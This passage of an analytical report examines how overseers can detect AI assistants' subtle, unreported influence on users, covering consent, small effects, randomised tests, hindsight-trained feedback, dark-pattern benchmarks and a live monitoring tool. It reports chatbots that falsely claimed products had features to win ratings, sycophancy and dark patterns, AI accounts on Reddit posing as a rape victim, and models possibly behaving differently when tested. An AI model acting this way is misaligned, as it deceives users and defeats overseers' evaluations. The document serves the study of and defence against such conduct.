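People who enjoy an assistant's praise, or are content to let it choose for them, may not want an overseer to interfere. Overriding their preferences for their own good would be paternalistic. An overseer who stopped an assistant from choosing a restaurant for an indecisive couple, on the grounds that they ought to choose for themselves, would replace the couple's judgement with the overseer's own.

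The objection is weaker when people do not know what they are accepting. Requiring the saver's assistant to mention the withdrawal charge would inform the saver without taking away any choice. Cases where people notice the influence and welcome it are harder, because the overseer has nothing to reveal.

Consent could mean that someone agreed to the influence beforehand, or that they would endorse it afterwards if they understood it. Salvi and colleagues' experiment provides some evidence on both. After choosing a book, people could keep it or take a dollar instead, and between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people decide again. In each of the three groups with a persuasive chatbot, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, compared with 1.2 points in the search group.

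Learning about the persuasion therefore made some people value their choice less, but most of those who had kept their book still kept it. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that people largely stood by their choices. Keeping the sponsored book is only a partial endorsement, though, because the alternative was a dollar, not the book the person would have picked without the chatbot's help. Someone could keep a decent book and still have preferred a different one.

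Agreement given beforehand can also be poorly informed. One group knew from the start that the chatbot would promote certain products and saw labels on them, but many still failed to identify which ones it had favoured. When the researchers explained everything at the end, this group's willingness to keep the book fell as much as it did among people who had received no warning. The general notice had apparently not given them the information they needed about their own choice.

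Disclosure can still help separate influence that people accept from influence that depends on their ignorance. If an influence disappears once people understand it, they probably had not agreed to it. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect on their belief in conspiracy theories. They knew what it was doing and found its arguments convincing anyway, so an overseer would have little reason to protect them from it. But an influence can persist after disclosure without people having consented to it. Warnings did not reduce the effect of the biased autocomplete tool described earlier, and most of its users denied that it had influenced them.

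The law already treats some apparent consent as defective. Luguri and Strahilevitz argue that when a dark pattern leads someone into a contract, the person's consent could be voidable, meaning they could ask to undo the contract. This remedy helps only people who later discover that the dark pattern influenced them.

A user's consent also doesn't cover harm to anyone else. Participants who talked to Cheng and colleagues' approving chatbot became less willing to apologise to the other person in the dispute, who had not consented to the chatbot's influence. The charge of paternalism is strongest when an adult understands the influence, welcomes it, and is the only person it harms. An overseer could reasonably leave those cases until last.

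### Whose values the overseer applies

If users do not object to an influence, someone else has to decide whether it is harmful, and that person's politics or tastes may affect the decision. An overseer who dislikes a policy might judge good arguments for it to be manipulative. User feedback is a poor check on such mistakes, because a user who never noticed a true and useful argument will not complain when it disappears.

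Developers have already made choices of this kind, so leaving assistants alone would not make them neutral. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested systems from six developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, in 7,500 scripted conversations. The simulated users were identical except for a randomly assigned political identity, which they revealed before asking a question. On contested subjects, such as abortion and Catalan independence, the systems differed widely in whether they agreed with the user, argued or stayed silent. Users could not see that the response depended on which system they used.

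An overseer can reduce the problem by choosing a standard that other people have reason to accept. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx propose one called DeliberationBench, based on deliberative polls, in which ordinary citizens give their opinions before and after receiving balanced information and discussing an issue. The researchers had 4,088 Americans discuss 65 policy proposals with six leading language models, and judged the models' influence against opinion changes from four earlier polls. This standard measures whether an AI moves people as careful discussion would, rather than towards the overseer's view.

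Somebody still has to decide what counts as balanced information, and no deliberative poll exists for most of the questions people ask an assistant. For savings accounts, overseers can use a less disputed standard, such as whether people paid charges they would have avoided if they had known about them. Overseers have the weakest authority over influence on political and moral opinions, where people disagree about what a better outcome would be.

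### Suspicion without evidence

The claim that the most dangerous influence is the kind nobody notices can become impossible to disprove. If complaints show that a tactic is harmful, and a lack of complaints shows that it is harmful and well hidden, then no observation could count in the tactic's favour. Psychologists have had a similar dispute over small effects. Götz and colleagues argued in a 2022 article that small effects become meaningful at scale and over time. *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?* replies that such claims need empirical evidence or at least falsifiable reasoning, because otherwise people could use them to justify the importance of any small effect.

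A lack of complaints about a tactic is hardly evidence either way, so an overseer needs some other reason to suspect it, such as a reward that favours it. The overseer then needs a measurement that could show the suspicion to be wrong. Kalla's experiment tested one fear about AI in this way. An overseer could decide in advance how large an effect would justify action, and drop the investigation if the effect is smaller.

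Some harms are too rare or too serious to test in this way. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* points out that a persuasion attempt which seems to fail may still create doubt, or affect vulnerable people whom the researchers did not test. For the most serious crimes, such as terrorism, even a low success rate matters. In such cases an overseer can look for attempts instead of effects, since a chatbot that argues for terrorism needs correcting whether or not it has convinced anyone. This exception would not justify being as suspicious of a cheerful tone.

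### Whether small effects add up

The best reason to worry about weak influence comes from public health. *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* explains Geoffrey Rose's point that a large number of people at small risk can produce more cases of a disease than a small number at high risk. If a million users each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious harm from an assistant's omissions, about 1,000 will suffer it. If 10,000 users of a more aggressive app each have a 1 in 20 chance, about 500 will.

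Even Kalla's tiny effect could matter politically. The stealth chatbot argued against each participant's existing view, so some of the shifts it caused would have cancelled out. A company that wanted one side to win would push everyone in the same direction. A shift of one percentage point on a yes-or-no question would change the margin by two points, which could decide a very close referendum if the effect was real and the chatbot reached every voter.

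According to *Combating Disease Mongering*, Rose also warned that when a measure targets everyone, each person has only a small chance of benefiting but faces any side effects. A warning on every chatbot reply would have the same drawback. It might help the few people a reply would mislead, but it would interrupt everyone else.

Adding effects over time is more doubtful than adding them across people, because influence can fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, roughly 40% of the effect of a persuasive conversation remained after a month. Suppose a chatbot shifts someone by an amount *d* every month, and 40% of their accumulated shift survives from each month to the next. After many months, the total approaches:

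d × (1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + …) = d ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.67d

Under these assumptions, a lifetime of persuasion would have less than twice the effect of the first month. If two months of stealth persuasion had produced a shift of 0.034 standard deviations, continuing forever would raise it only to about 0.04. If none of the effect faded, the shift would reach about 0.2 after a year. The 40% figure comes from overt conversations, and opinions that people think are their own might last longer, so the actual shift could be somewhere in between.

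Repetition can also change how people respond. For example, they may habituate, meaning that they get used to something and respond less. *Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term* argues that a common example of small effects accumulating is too optimistic even in ideal conditions, without complications such as habituation. It also criticises the idea that doubters must prove an effect will not accumulate.

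Sometimes a repeated message backfires. The Harvard School of Public Health describes an experiment in which researchers repeatedly showed 845 people messages about climate change. People who viewed scientific authority favorably became more supportive of measures against climate change. The others found the messages increasingly tiring and became less supportive. A chatbot that repeated the same argument to both groups might barely change the average opinion while pushing the groups further apart.

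Harm from one-off decisions can accumulate more reliably than harm from changed attitudes. When a saver is influenced to open an account with a hidden charge, the contract stays in force even if the effect on their opinions fades within a week. Each additional saver who does the same adds to the total harm, even if no one becomes easier to persuade. Small influences on purchases and contracts are therefore a better reason for oversight than small influences on attitudes that people can easily change back.

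### The missing persuasion in the real world

If AI were already changing many people's minds, some sign of it should have appeared by now. Tadepalli looked for one in the 2026 American midterm elections, in which campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads. Republicans spent about 90% of this and lost badly, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. This is weak evidence, because many things affect an election and the Republicans might have done even worse without the ads, but it does count against a very large effect.

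Results from campaign chatbots are more directly relevant. One campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot. If all of them had shifted as much as Kalla's overt group, the average shift among all targeted voters would have been about 0.006 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the estimate for stealth persuasion. Campaign text messages are easier to ignore than an assistant someone uses every day, so on these figures stealth persuasion through a popular assistant could matter more, even though it is much weaker per person.

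Foreign influence operations have fared no better. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models described five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how widely such campaigns spread. Some used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Simon cites an estimate that chatbots could persuade a voter for $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving is too small to transform elections.

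An experiment on Reddit is an important exception. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, describes how researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts ranked around the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. They also lied about who they were. One posed as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor, and the people they argued with had no way to know. The researchers abandoned the study after the deception came out and caused a backlash. Linch still gives more weight to the scarcity of real-world effects, and concludes that current AI is probably between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in general.

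The forum's users had asked for arguments, so no one had to win their attention first. The same is true of everyday assistants, because people come to them for advice. Tadepalli deliberately considered only political and social media messages, and most of the missing evidence concerns persuaders who had to win an audience. We can infer much less from its absence about an assistant that recommends a product or approves of a plan. Such influence also might not leave a visible sign like an election result. If an assistant steered a few thousand people into unsuitable savings accounts, their decisions would be hard to distinguish from ordinary poor choices.

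Future systems could have far more opportunities to influence people. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that if nobody took precautions, a powerful AI could persuade most people of something slightly outlandish, such as that a long-standing adviser was secretly working against them. People who got most of their information from the AI might never think to check the claim. Today's evidence can't settle whether this will happen, but it does suggest monitoring how much people rely on assistants, because a lack of reach and trust has so far limited AI persuasion more than a lack of good arguments.

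### When the priority claim holds

Unresented influence deserves priority when users can easily leave a product, so that the tactics they dislike disappear, and when the remaining tactics affect many people as they make decisions. A general-purpose assistant that recommends books or savings accounts fits this description well. It reaches people who have asked for advice, and a developer can fix a recommendation that leaves out a charge with little downside for anyone. The case for priority is stronger if the developer trains on user approval or earns money from the recommendation.

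Unresented influence does not deserve more oversight than resented influence when the resented tactics persist anyway. A regulator choosing between a companion app that begs lonely people to stay and an assistant that is slightly too cheerful should start with the companion app. The same is true when the unresented influence hardly changes anyone, as in Kalla's experiment, or when people would still accept it after learning how it works.

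Many cases will fall between these, and the overseer will have to estimate the harm. When two tactics do similar harm, the share that feedback corrects can decide which is more urgent, but it can't easily make up for a large difference in harm. If begging harms each user ten times as much as an omission does and reaches as many people, complaints would have to remove more than 90% of the harm from begging before the omission became more urgent, even if they removed none of the harm from the omission. The overseer also doesn't have to eliminate all begging before moving on, and once the worst examples are gone, it may well do more good to work on the saver's withdrawal charge.

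## How to detect influence that users do not report

An overseer can't rely on savers to report that the assistant left out the withdrawal charge, because most of them don't know about the charge. Some detection methods measure what people do or think after being influenced, and others examine the assistant's replies without involving users.

### Comparing a reply with a neutral version

The most direct way to find an effect that users do not report is a randomised experiment, because it does not depend on them noticing the effect. The overseer writes two versions of a reply that differ in one respect, assigns users to them at random, and compares what the two groups do next. For the saver, one version would mention the withdrawal charge and the other would leave it out. Because assignment is random, if the share of users who open the account differs by more than chance would explain, the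 omission must be the cause.

Evidence of this kind can matter in court. Luguri and Strahilevitz describe an American case in which a company signed people up for discount clubs, at $10 to $20 a month, while they shopped on other companies' websites. The customers said the sign-up screens looked like confirmation pages for the purchase they had just made. Their expert witness said the company had designed the screens to get people to buy without realising it, but apparently offered no data on how many people the screens confused. Partly for that reason, an appeals court sided with the company in 2018. A randomised comparison with a plainer screen could have provided that data.

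The legal rule that Luguri and Strahilevitz propose, under which a design is presumptively unlawful if it more than doubles acceptance, relies on such a comparison. If a share T of people accept an offer under the design and a share C accept it under a neutral version, the fraction of acceptances caused by the design is:

(T − C) / T = 1 − C/T

This fraction is more than half whenever T is more than twice C. For the mild screens in Luguri and Strahilevitz's identity-theft experiment, it is 1 − 11.3/25.8, or 56%. They chose one half because American civil courts often ask whether something is "more likely than not". The formula assumes that the design does not deter anyone who would have accepted the neutral offer. If it does, the formula undercounts the decisions the design changed.

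The rule works badly for popular products. Suppose 40% of people would buy something under a neutral design and a manipulative one raises this to 60%. The manipulative design changes the decisions of 20 people in 100, more than the mild screens did. The rule would still allow it, because it caused only a third of the purchases. If at least half of people would buy the product anyway, no design could break the rule.

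Luguri and Strahilevitz recognise that the rule would miss such cases and suggest adding a broader test that considers what the company knew, whether the design works especially well on vulnerable people, and how much it costs them. Regret would count as evidence of cost. For example, a court could look for customers who cancelled a term they hadn't realised they had accepted, or who paid for a service they never used. Evidence that customers were happy with what they bought would count in the company's favour.

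Small effects require large experiments. For a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the average share of people who accept, and d is the difference between the groups. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% takes about 200 people per group, but a rise from 10% to 11% takes about 15,000. A company with millions of users can easily run the larger experiment, while an outside researcher who pays each participant usually can't. A regulator might therefore need the power to require such experiments or to see the ones companies already run.

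It can also be hard to say what counts as neutral. Luguri and Strahilevitz think most people would agree that "Accept" and "Decline" buttons of the same size, colour and font are neutral. They expect more disputes over graphics and the number of options, and warn that partisan experts might choose whichever baseline gives the answer they want. Neutrality is even harder to define in conversation, because every reply has a tone and puts some facts before others. Even a reply that avoids taking sides can influence people, as when participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments took neutral replies as approval.

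One baseline is the person's own state before they used the system. Carroll and colleagues point out that people change for many other reasons, and some changes are good, as when a news service keeps its readers informed. They also describe attempts to estimate how people would have changed without the system. Comparing an assistant's users with people who had no assistant would measure its whole influence, but it wouldn't show which part of a reply was responsible. An overseer can often avoid defining neutrality by changing one fact or phrase at a time. This works for the withdrawal charge, but only if someone already suspects the charge matters.

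Averages can also hide influence. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people discussed everyday questions, such as whether to start investing, with GPT-4o. Some versions of the chatbot had a hidden aim, either harmful or benign. People rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The median change was close to zero, but individual ratings moved by about 16 points on average, some up and some down. Much of this movement may come from ordinary advice or imprecise use of the slider. But a sycophantic assistant could make both sides of a dispute more certain while leaving the average opinion unchanged, so an overseer should also check whether people's opinions end up further apart.

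### Telling people about the influence

A randomised comparison can show that a reply changed people's decisions, but not whether they would object if they knew it had. To find out, an overseer can let people make a choice, reveal the influence to a random half of them, and give everyone a chance to reconsider. The uninformed half is necessary because some people change their minds whenever they get a second chance. The difference in how many people change their choice in each half shows how many choices depended on people not knowing about the influence.

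In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) asked people to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a document that states which medical treatments someone would want if they became too ill to say. The form had a default answer, and the researchers told people about it either before they completed the form or afterwards, when they could revise their answers. The default influenced people's choices despite the disclosure.

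This suggests that defaults don't depend on secrecy, but it doesn't show that people approved of the default they were given. Some may have had no firm preference about a decision they were only imagining, and others may have taken the default as a recommendation. Salvi and colleagues' book experiment came closer to measuring approval because, after learning about the promotion, people had to choose between keeping the sponsored book and taking real money.

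Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude includes a version of the disclosure test for Claude to apply to itself. Claude should treat it as a warning sign of manipulation if it is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, or in a way it expects would upset the person if they found out. The test is most useful when a model has a hidden purpose, such as promoting a sponsor's account. It is less useful for habits picked up in training, because a model can't disclose an influence it hasn't identified. For example, an assistant that leaves out drawbacks because raters preferred cheerful replies may be unable to explain accurately why it does so.

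People's reactions to disclosure can understate or overstate an influence. Someone who has already opened an account may defend the decision to avoid feeling foolish. Others may object to an influence that did nothing, as the students did with the power saw in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment. Wording also matters, since "This reply was brief" and "this reply left out a charge that could cost you £400" could describe the same omission but would produce very different reactions. An overseer should therefore tell people the specific fact they missed and see whether they change their decision, as well as asking how they feel.

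An overseer could also test whether people understand the system. Carroll and colleagues suggest this as an indirect measure of covertness, since a system has less room to influence people covertly if they know how it works. For example, the overseer could ask savers to predict whether the assistant will mention charges, and then show them what it does. People who expect it to list every charge are at greater risk than people who know that it often doesn't. This test avoids asking people whether the assistant influenced them, which they are bad at judging.

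### Waiting for the consequences

A third approach is to ask for ratings later, once people have seen how the advice turned out. Companies rarely want to wait years to train a model, and exposing people to bad outcomes for an experiment would be unethical. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore simulate the consequences in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation).

In the main experiment, a chatbot advised simulated customers who were choosing between three products. The chatbot could see a table of each product's features, but the customers had to ask about them. Each customer chose a product or decided to buy nothing. A language model then simulated what happened next, for instance that a new television turned out to lack the resolution the customer wanted. The customer rated the chatbot only after this simulation. In a comparison version, customers rated the chatbot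 straight after the conversation. Apart from the timing of the feedback, training was much the same as ordinary RLHF.

The researchers scored how well each customer had really done. Customers who bought nothing scored 0, and those who bought a product without the required feature scored −1. Those who bought a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price they paid, so someone who paid $500 when the cheapest suitable option was $400 scored 0.8.

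The chatbots were small Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a larger one with 70 billion played the customers and simulated the outcomes. Each task used 11,000 comparisons between pairs of conversations. Training on immediate ratings steadily raised customers' satisfaction but pushed their real score below zero, which means that on average they would have done better to buy nothing. Training with hindsight raised both, and the real score ended above zero. When a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution and none of the three had it, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that two of them did, while the one trained with hindsight said that none did.

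The same pattern appeared in restaurant recommendations and course advice. A study with real people also found that hindsight training improved their results and satisfaction. After training only on shopping conversations, the hindsight models did better on published tests of truthfulness, while the models trained on immediate ratings did worse than before training.

Liang and colleagues explain the difference by asking whose beliefs the rating depends on. Suppose an account would earn the saver £300 more than an ordinary one if they left the money alone for five years, but would leave them £400 worse off if they withdrew it early. There is a 50% chance that they will need the money. A saver who doesn't know about the charge expects to break even if they withdraw early, so the two kinds of feedback reflect different values:

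Value the saver expects = 0.5 × £300 + 0.5 × £0 = £150

Average value in hindsight = 0.5 × £300 + 0.5 × (−£400) = −£50

An assistant can raise the first figure by hiding the withdrawal charge, but not the second. This holds even if the simulation is inaccurate, as long as its errors don't depend on what the assistant told the saver. But a simulation that leaves out the charge will still reward bad advice. Accuracy therefore matters less for removing the incentive to deceive than for making the advice good.

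Hindsight works only if people find out what they missed. The researchers compared partial hindsight, in which customers learned some of the relevant facts, with full hindsight, in which they learned all of them. In real life people usually get the partial kind. The customer who paid $500 may be happy with the product and never hear about the cheaper one. A saver who does pay the charge may blame the bank, and a rating collected five years later would then be as favourable as the first.

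The method fails completely when nothing ever corrects a false belief. A buyer can discover that a television lacks 8K resolution, but someone whom a chatbot has persuaded of a conspiracy theory may believe it for life and grow surer over time that the advice was good. Some of the Claude users described earlier, who adopted false beliefs and still rated the conversations highly, were probably in this position. For claims like these, an overseer has to check the facts instead of waiting for users to do so. Political and moral opinions are even harder, because later events may not show whether changing one's mind was a mistake.

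### Benchmarks and the models that judge them

Benchmarks test what the assistant says, so they can detect a tactic before any user encounters it. Researchers write standard prompts, collect replies from several models, and check each reply for a particular behaviour. Another language model usually does the checking because there are too many replies for people to read.

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen et al., 2025) applied this method to dark patterns, using 660 prompts across six categories. These include bias towards the developer's own brand, attempts to befriend users so that they come back, and "sneaking", which means changing a text's meaning while summarising or rephrasing it. Fourteen models answered the prompts, and three of them also judged every reply. Dark patterns appeared in 48% of cases on average. Sneaking was the most common, at 79%, and sycophancy the least, at 13%.

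The models date from 2024 or earlier, so these scores are weak evidence about current assistants. The prompts were also designed to provoke the behaviour, so 48% is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use. The sycophancy figure is low, but such figures depend heavily on how sycophancy is defined. Kran and colleagues looked for dishonesty that reinforced a user's existing views, whereas Cheng and colleagues measured how often assistants sided with people who were in the wrong, and found that they did so in about half of such cases.

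A newer benchmark, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), uses whole conversations. It turns 26 sets of criteria, some from existing benchmarks and others submitted by experts, into 809 specific behaviours. Of these, 460 are desirable, such as encouraging users to reflect, and 349 are harmful, such as discouraging them from seeing friends. For each behaviour, a language model wrote three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. Another model played the user for up to six turns and pressed the assistant at planned moments, for example by demanding a straight answer. A third model then read the conversation and judged whether the behaviour had occurred.

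Ten current models took part in 48,540 conversations. They showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the conversations that tested for one, and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1% of the conversations that tested for one. The models differed much more in avoiding harm, with scores from 29.8% to 68.4%, than in being helpful. They avoided inviting the user to keep chatting or come back in only 1.7% of conversations. Few users would complain about a friendly invitation to continue, so user feedback would not correct this behaviour, though most such invitations are probably harmless.

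These rates come from tests that apply deliberate pressure, so they don't measure how often the behaviours occur in everyday use. An audit of real conversations, such as the study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, measures that better. Six turns are also too few to show dependence developing over months. The benchmark measures assistants' behaviour rather than its effects on people, so an assistant that encourages reflection scores well even if nobody reflects.

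The judging model can also be wrong. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues asked outside experts to review a sample of conversations. On the four behaviours where several experts assessed the same conversations, the judge agreed with the majority in 83.3% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was 0.667, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts agreed with one another less often, between 44% and 73% of the time depending on the behaviour, so some criteria may have no settled correct answer.

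A judge model may also favour models from its own company. In DarkBench, the Gemini judge rated Gemini models as less biased towards their own brand than the GPT and Claude judges did. ImpactBench used a single judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, which was also one of the ten models tested. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked first overall and Luna second. That ranking may be accurate, but it would be sensible to check it by repeating the judgements with another company's model.

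A more basic problem is that a conversation could be full of manipulative phrases without changing anyone's beliefs, or contain none and still change them considerably. Shen and colleagues took nine scores from existing methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion and applied them to their 1,035 conversations. Eight had almost no correlation with how far people's beliefs had moved. The ninth, a simple rating of overall persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14.

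Asking models to predict each person's final rating worked better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 between predicted and actual changes. But the models also knew each person's starting rating, which helps because someone who starts near 100 can hardly go higher. GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 14 points, compared with about 16 for always guessing that the person hadn't changed. Overseers can't yet use such predictions in place of measuring people.

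A judge that sees only the conversation is unlikely to detect that a reply has left out a charge, as is a human rater who hasn't read the account's terms. An overseer can fix this by giving the judge the terms along with the reply and asking which important facts are missing. Developers should also be careful about training on a judge's verdicts, because a filter in Williams and colleagues' experiments removed the manipulation it detected but left subtler steering.

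### A watchdog for live conversations

A judging model can also warn users while they talk to a chatbot. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) built a monitor, separate from the chatbot, that reads every exchange. It appears on screen as a cartoon dog that barks when it detects one of five dark patterns.

The researchers asked 150 Americans to plan a trip to Paris and prepare a work presentation with a chatbot that used ten dark patterns at set points. At one point, it warmly recommended a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. Two groups learned about dark patterns beforehand, two got warnings from the dog during the conversation, and a control group got neither. One of the warned groups could dismiss each warning, while the other had to write a reply before continuing. Everyone could flag suspicious messages.

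80% of participants flagged none of the ten manipulative messages, but the dismissible warnings changed what people did. The control group followed 71.7% of the chatbot's manipulative recommendations, compared with 53.7% for the group with dismissible warnings. The share who took the worse hotel option fell from 50% to 13%. The people who had to write a reply followed 63%, which was not reliably different from either of the other groups. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed modest effects.

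An overseer who judged the tool by how many tactics people flagged would have concluded that it didn't work. Flattery was especially hard to catch. People flagged it 4% of the time and followed the suggestion that came with it 77% of the time, the highest rate for any tactic.

The monitor made many mistakes. It agreed with the researchers' script 92% of the time when they chose it from nine candidates, but only about 80% of the time during the experiment. In the group with dismissible warnings, it missed an average of 1.3 of the ten planned tactics and flagged about 4 of the 18 other replies. If it performed equally well in ordinary use, and one reply in fifty contained a dark pattern, more than nine in ten of its warnings would be false. People would probably learn to ignore its warnings, or start to distrust good advice.

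Poonsiriwong and colleagues are also concerned that the monitor itself influences people without their awareness. The group that resisted best reported no greater awareness of manipulation than the others. A company could use the same tool to steer people towards its own products, so they recommend independent audits of the monitor as well. They also want it to run on the user's own device, because it has to read everything the user writes.

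### Checking models against written rules

An overseer can test a model's behaviour against its developer's written rules. OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company reorganised in October 2026, lists human agency among five values for its models, along with honesty and transparency. The 2025 version included a more specific rule that the assistant should not steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, and counted selective emphasis and concealing relevant facts as possible forms of steering.

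It could be hard to show that an assistant had an agenda when it left out the withdrawal charge. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition under which a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. An assistant that never finds out what happened to the saver's money might not meet this definition, even if it omits the charge every time. An overseer can avoid this problem by testing only whether the assistant discloses facts that would matter to the user's decision.

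The overseer counting how often the assistant omits known charges should vary details that ought to make no difference, such as how enthusiastic the user sounds or whether the bank advertises with the assistant's developer. If the assistant mentions the charge to doubtful savers but not to enthusiastic ones, it has probably learned to please people. If it omits only advertisers' charges, the overseer should look for a commercial motive.

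Even if a tester finds no violations in n independent trials, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/n, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. After 300 clean trials, the assistant might still omit the charge 1% of the time, which would affect 10,000 of every million savers. The estimate also assumes that the assistant behaves the same way with real users as it does in tests. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tried to make their simulated users convincing but couldn't rule out that some models detected the test and behaved differently.

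Rules about agency are harder to check than rules about disclosure, because people disagree about what respecting someone's agency requires. In one ImpactBench conversation, a simulated user asked GPT-5.6 Terra to help weigh a secure but dull job against a better one in another city. Terra set out the considerations and asked questions, but the user grew frustrated and demanded a definite answer. Terra replied, "Turn down this offer." Archiwaranguprok and colleagues count this as a failure, because the model made the decision for the user. But the user had asked it to, and OpenAI's Model Spec treats faithfulness to what people intend as the foundation of its other values. Before testing for compliance, a developer would have to say which consideration takes priority in such cases. Otherwise two honest testers could reach opposite verdicts on the same conversation.

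### Matching the method to what people miss

People can miss the stimulus, its effect on them or its purpose, and no single method is good at finding all three. In the saver's case, an overseer might first give a judging model the account's terms so that it can find the omission, then run a randomised comparison to see whether the omission changes decisions.

| Method | Missed stimulus | Missed effect | Missed purpose |
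|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised comparison | Detects its influence if testers know what to vary | Best method, given enough people | Cannot reveal it |
| Disclosure test | Shows whether people would choose differently once they know | Weak, because people may deny or imagine an effect | Best way to learn whether people object to it |
| Delayed feedback | Works if the consequences expose what was missing | Works if people trace the outcome to the advice | Rarely reveals it |
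| Benchmarks and audits | Work if the judge knows what should be there | Poor, because wording is a weak guide to changed beliefs | Can reveal a pattern, such as favouring one brand |
| Tests against written rules | Work well for rules about disclosing specific facts | Cannot measure it | Can suggest one if behaviour changes with who benefits |
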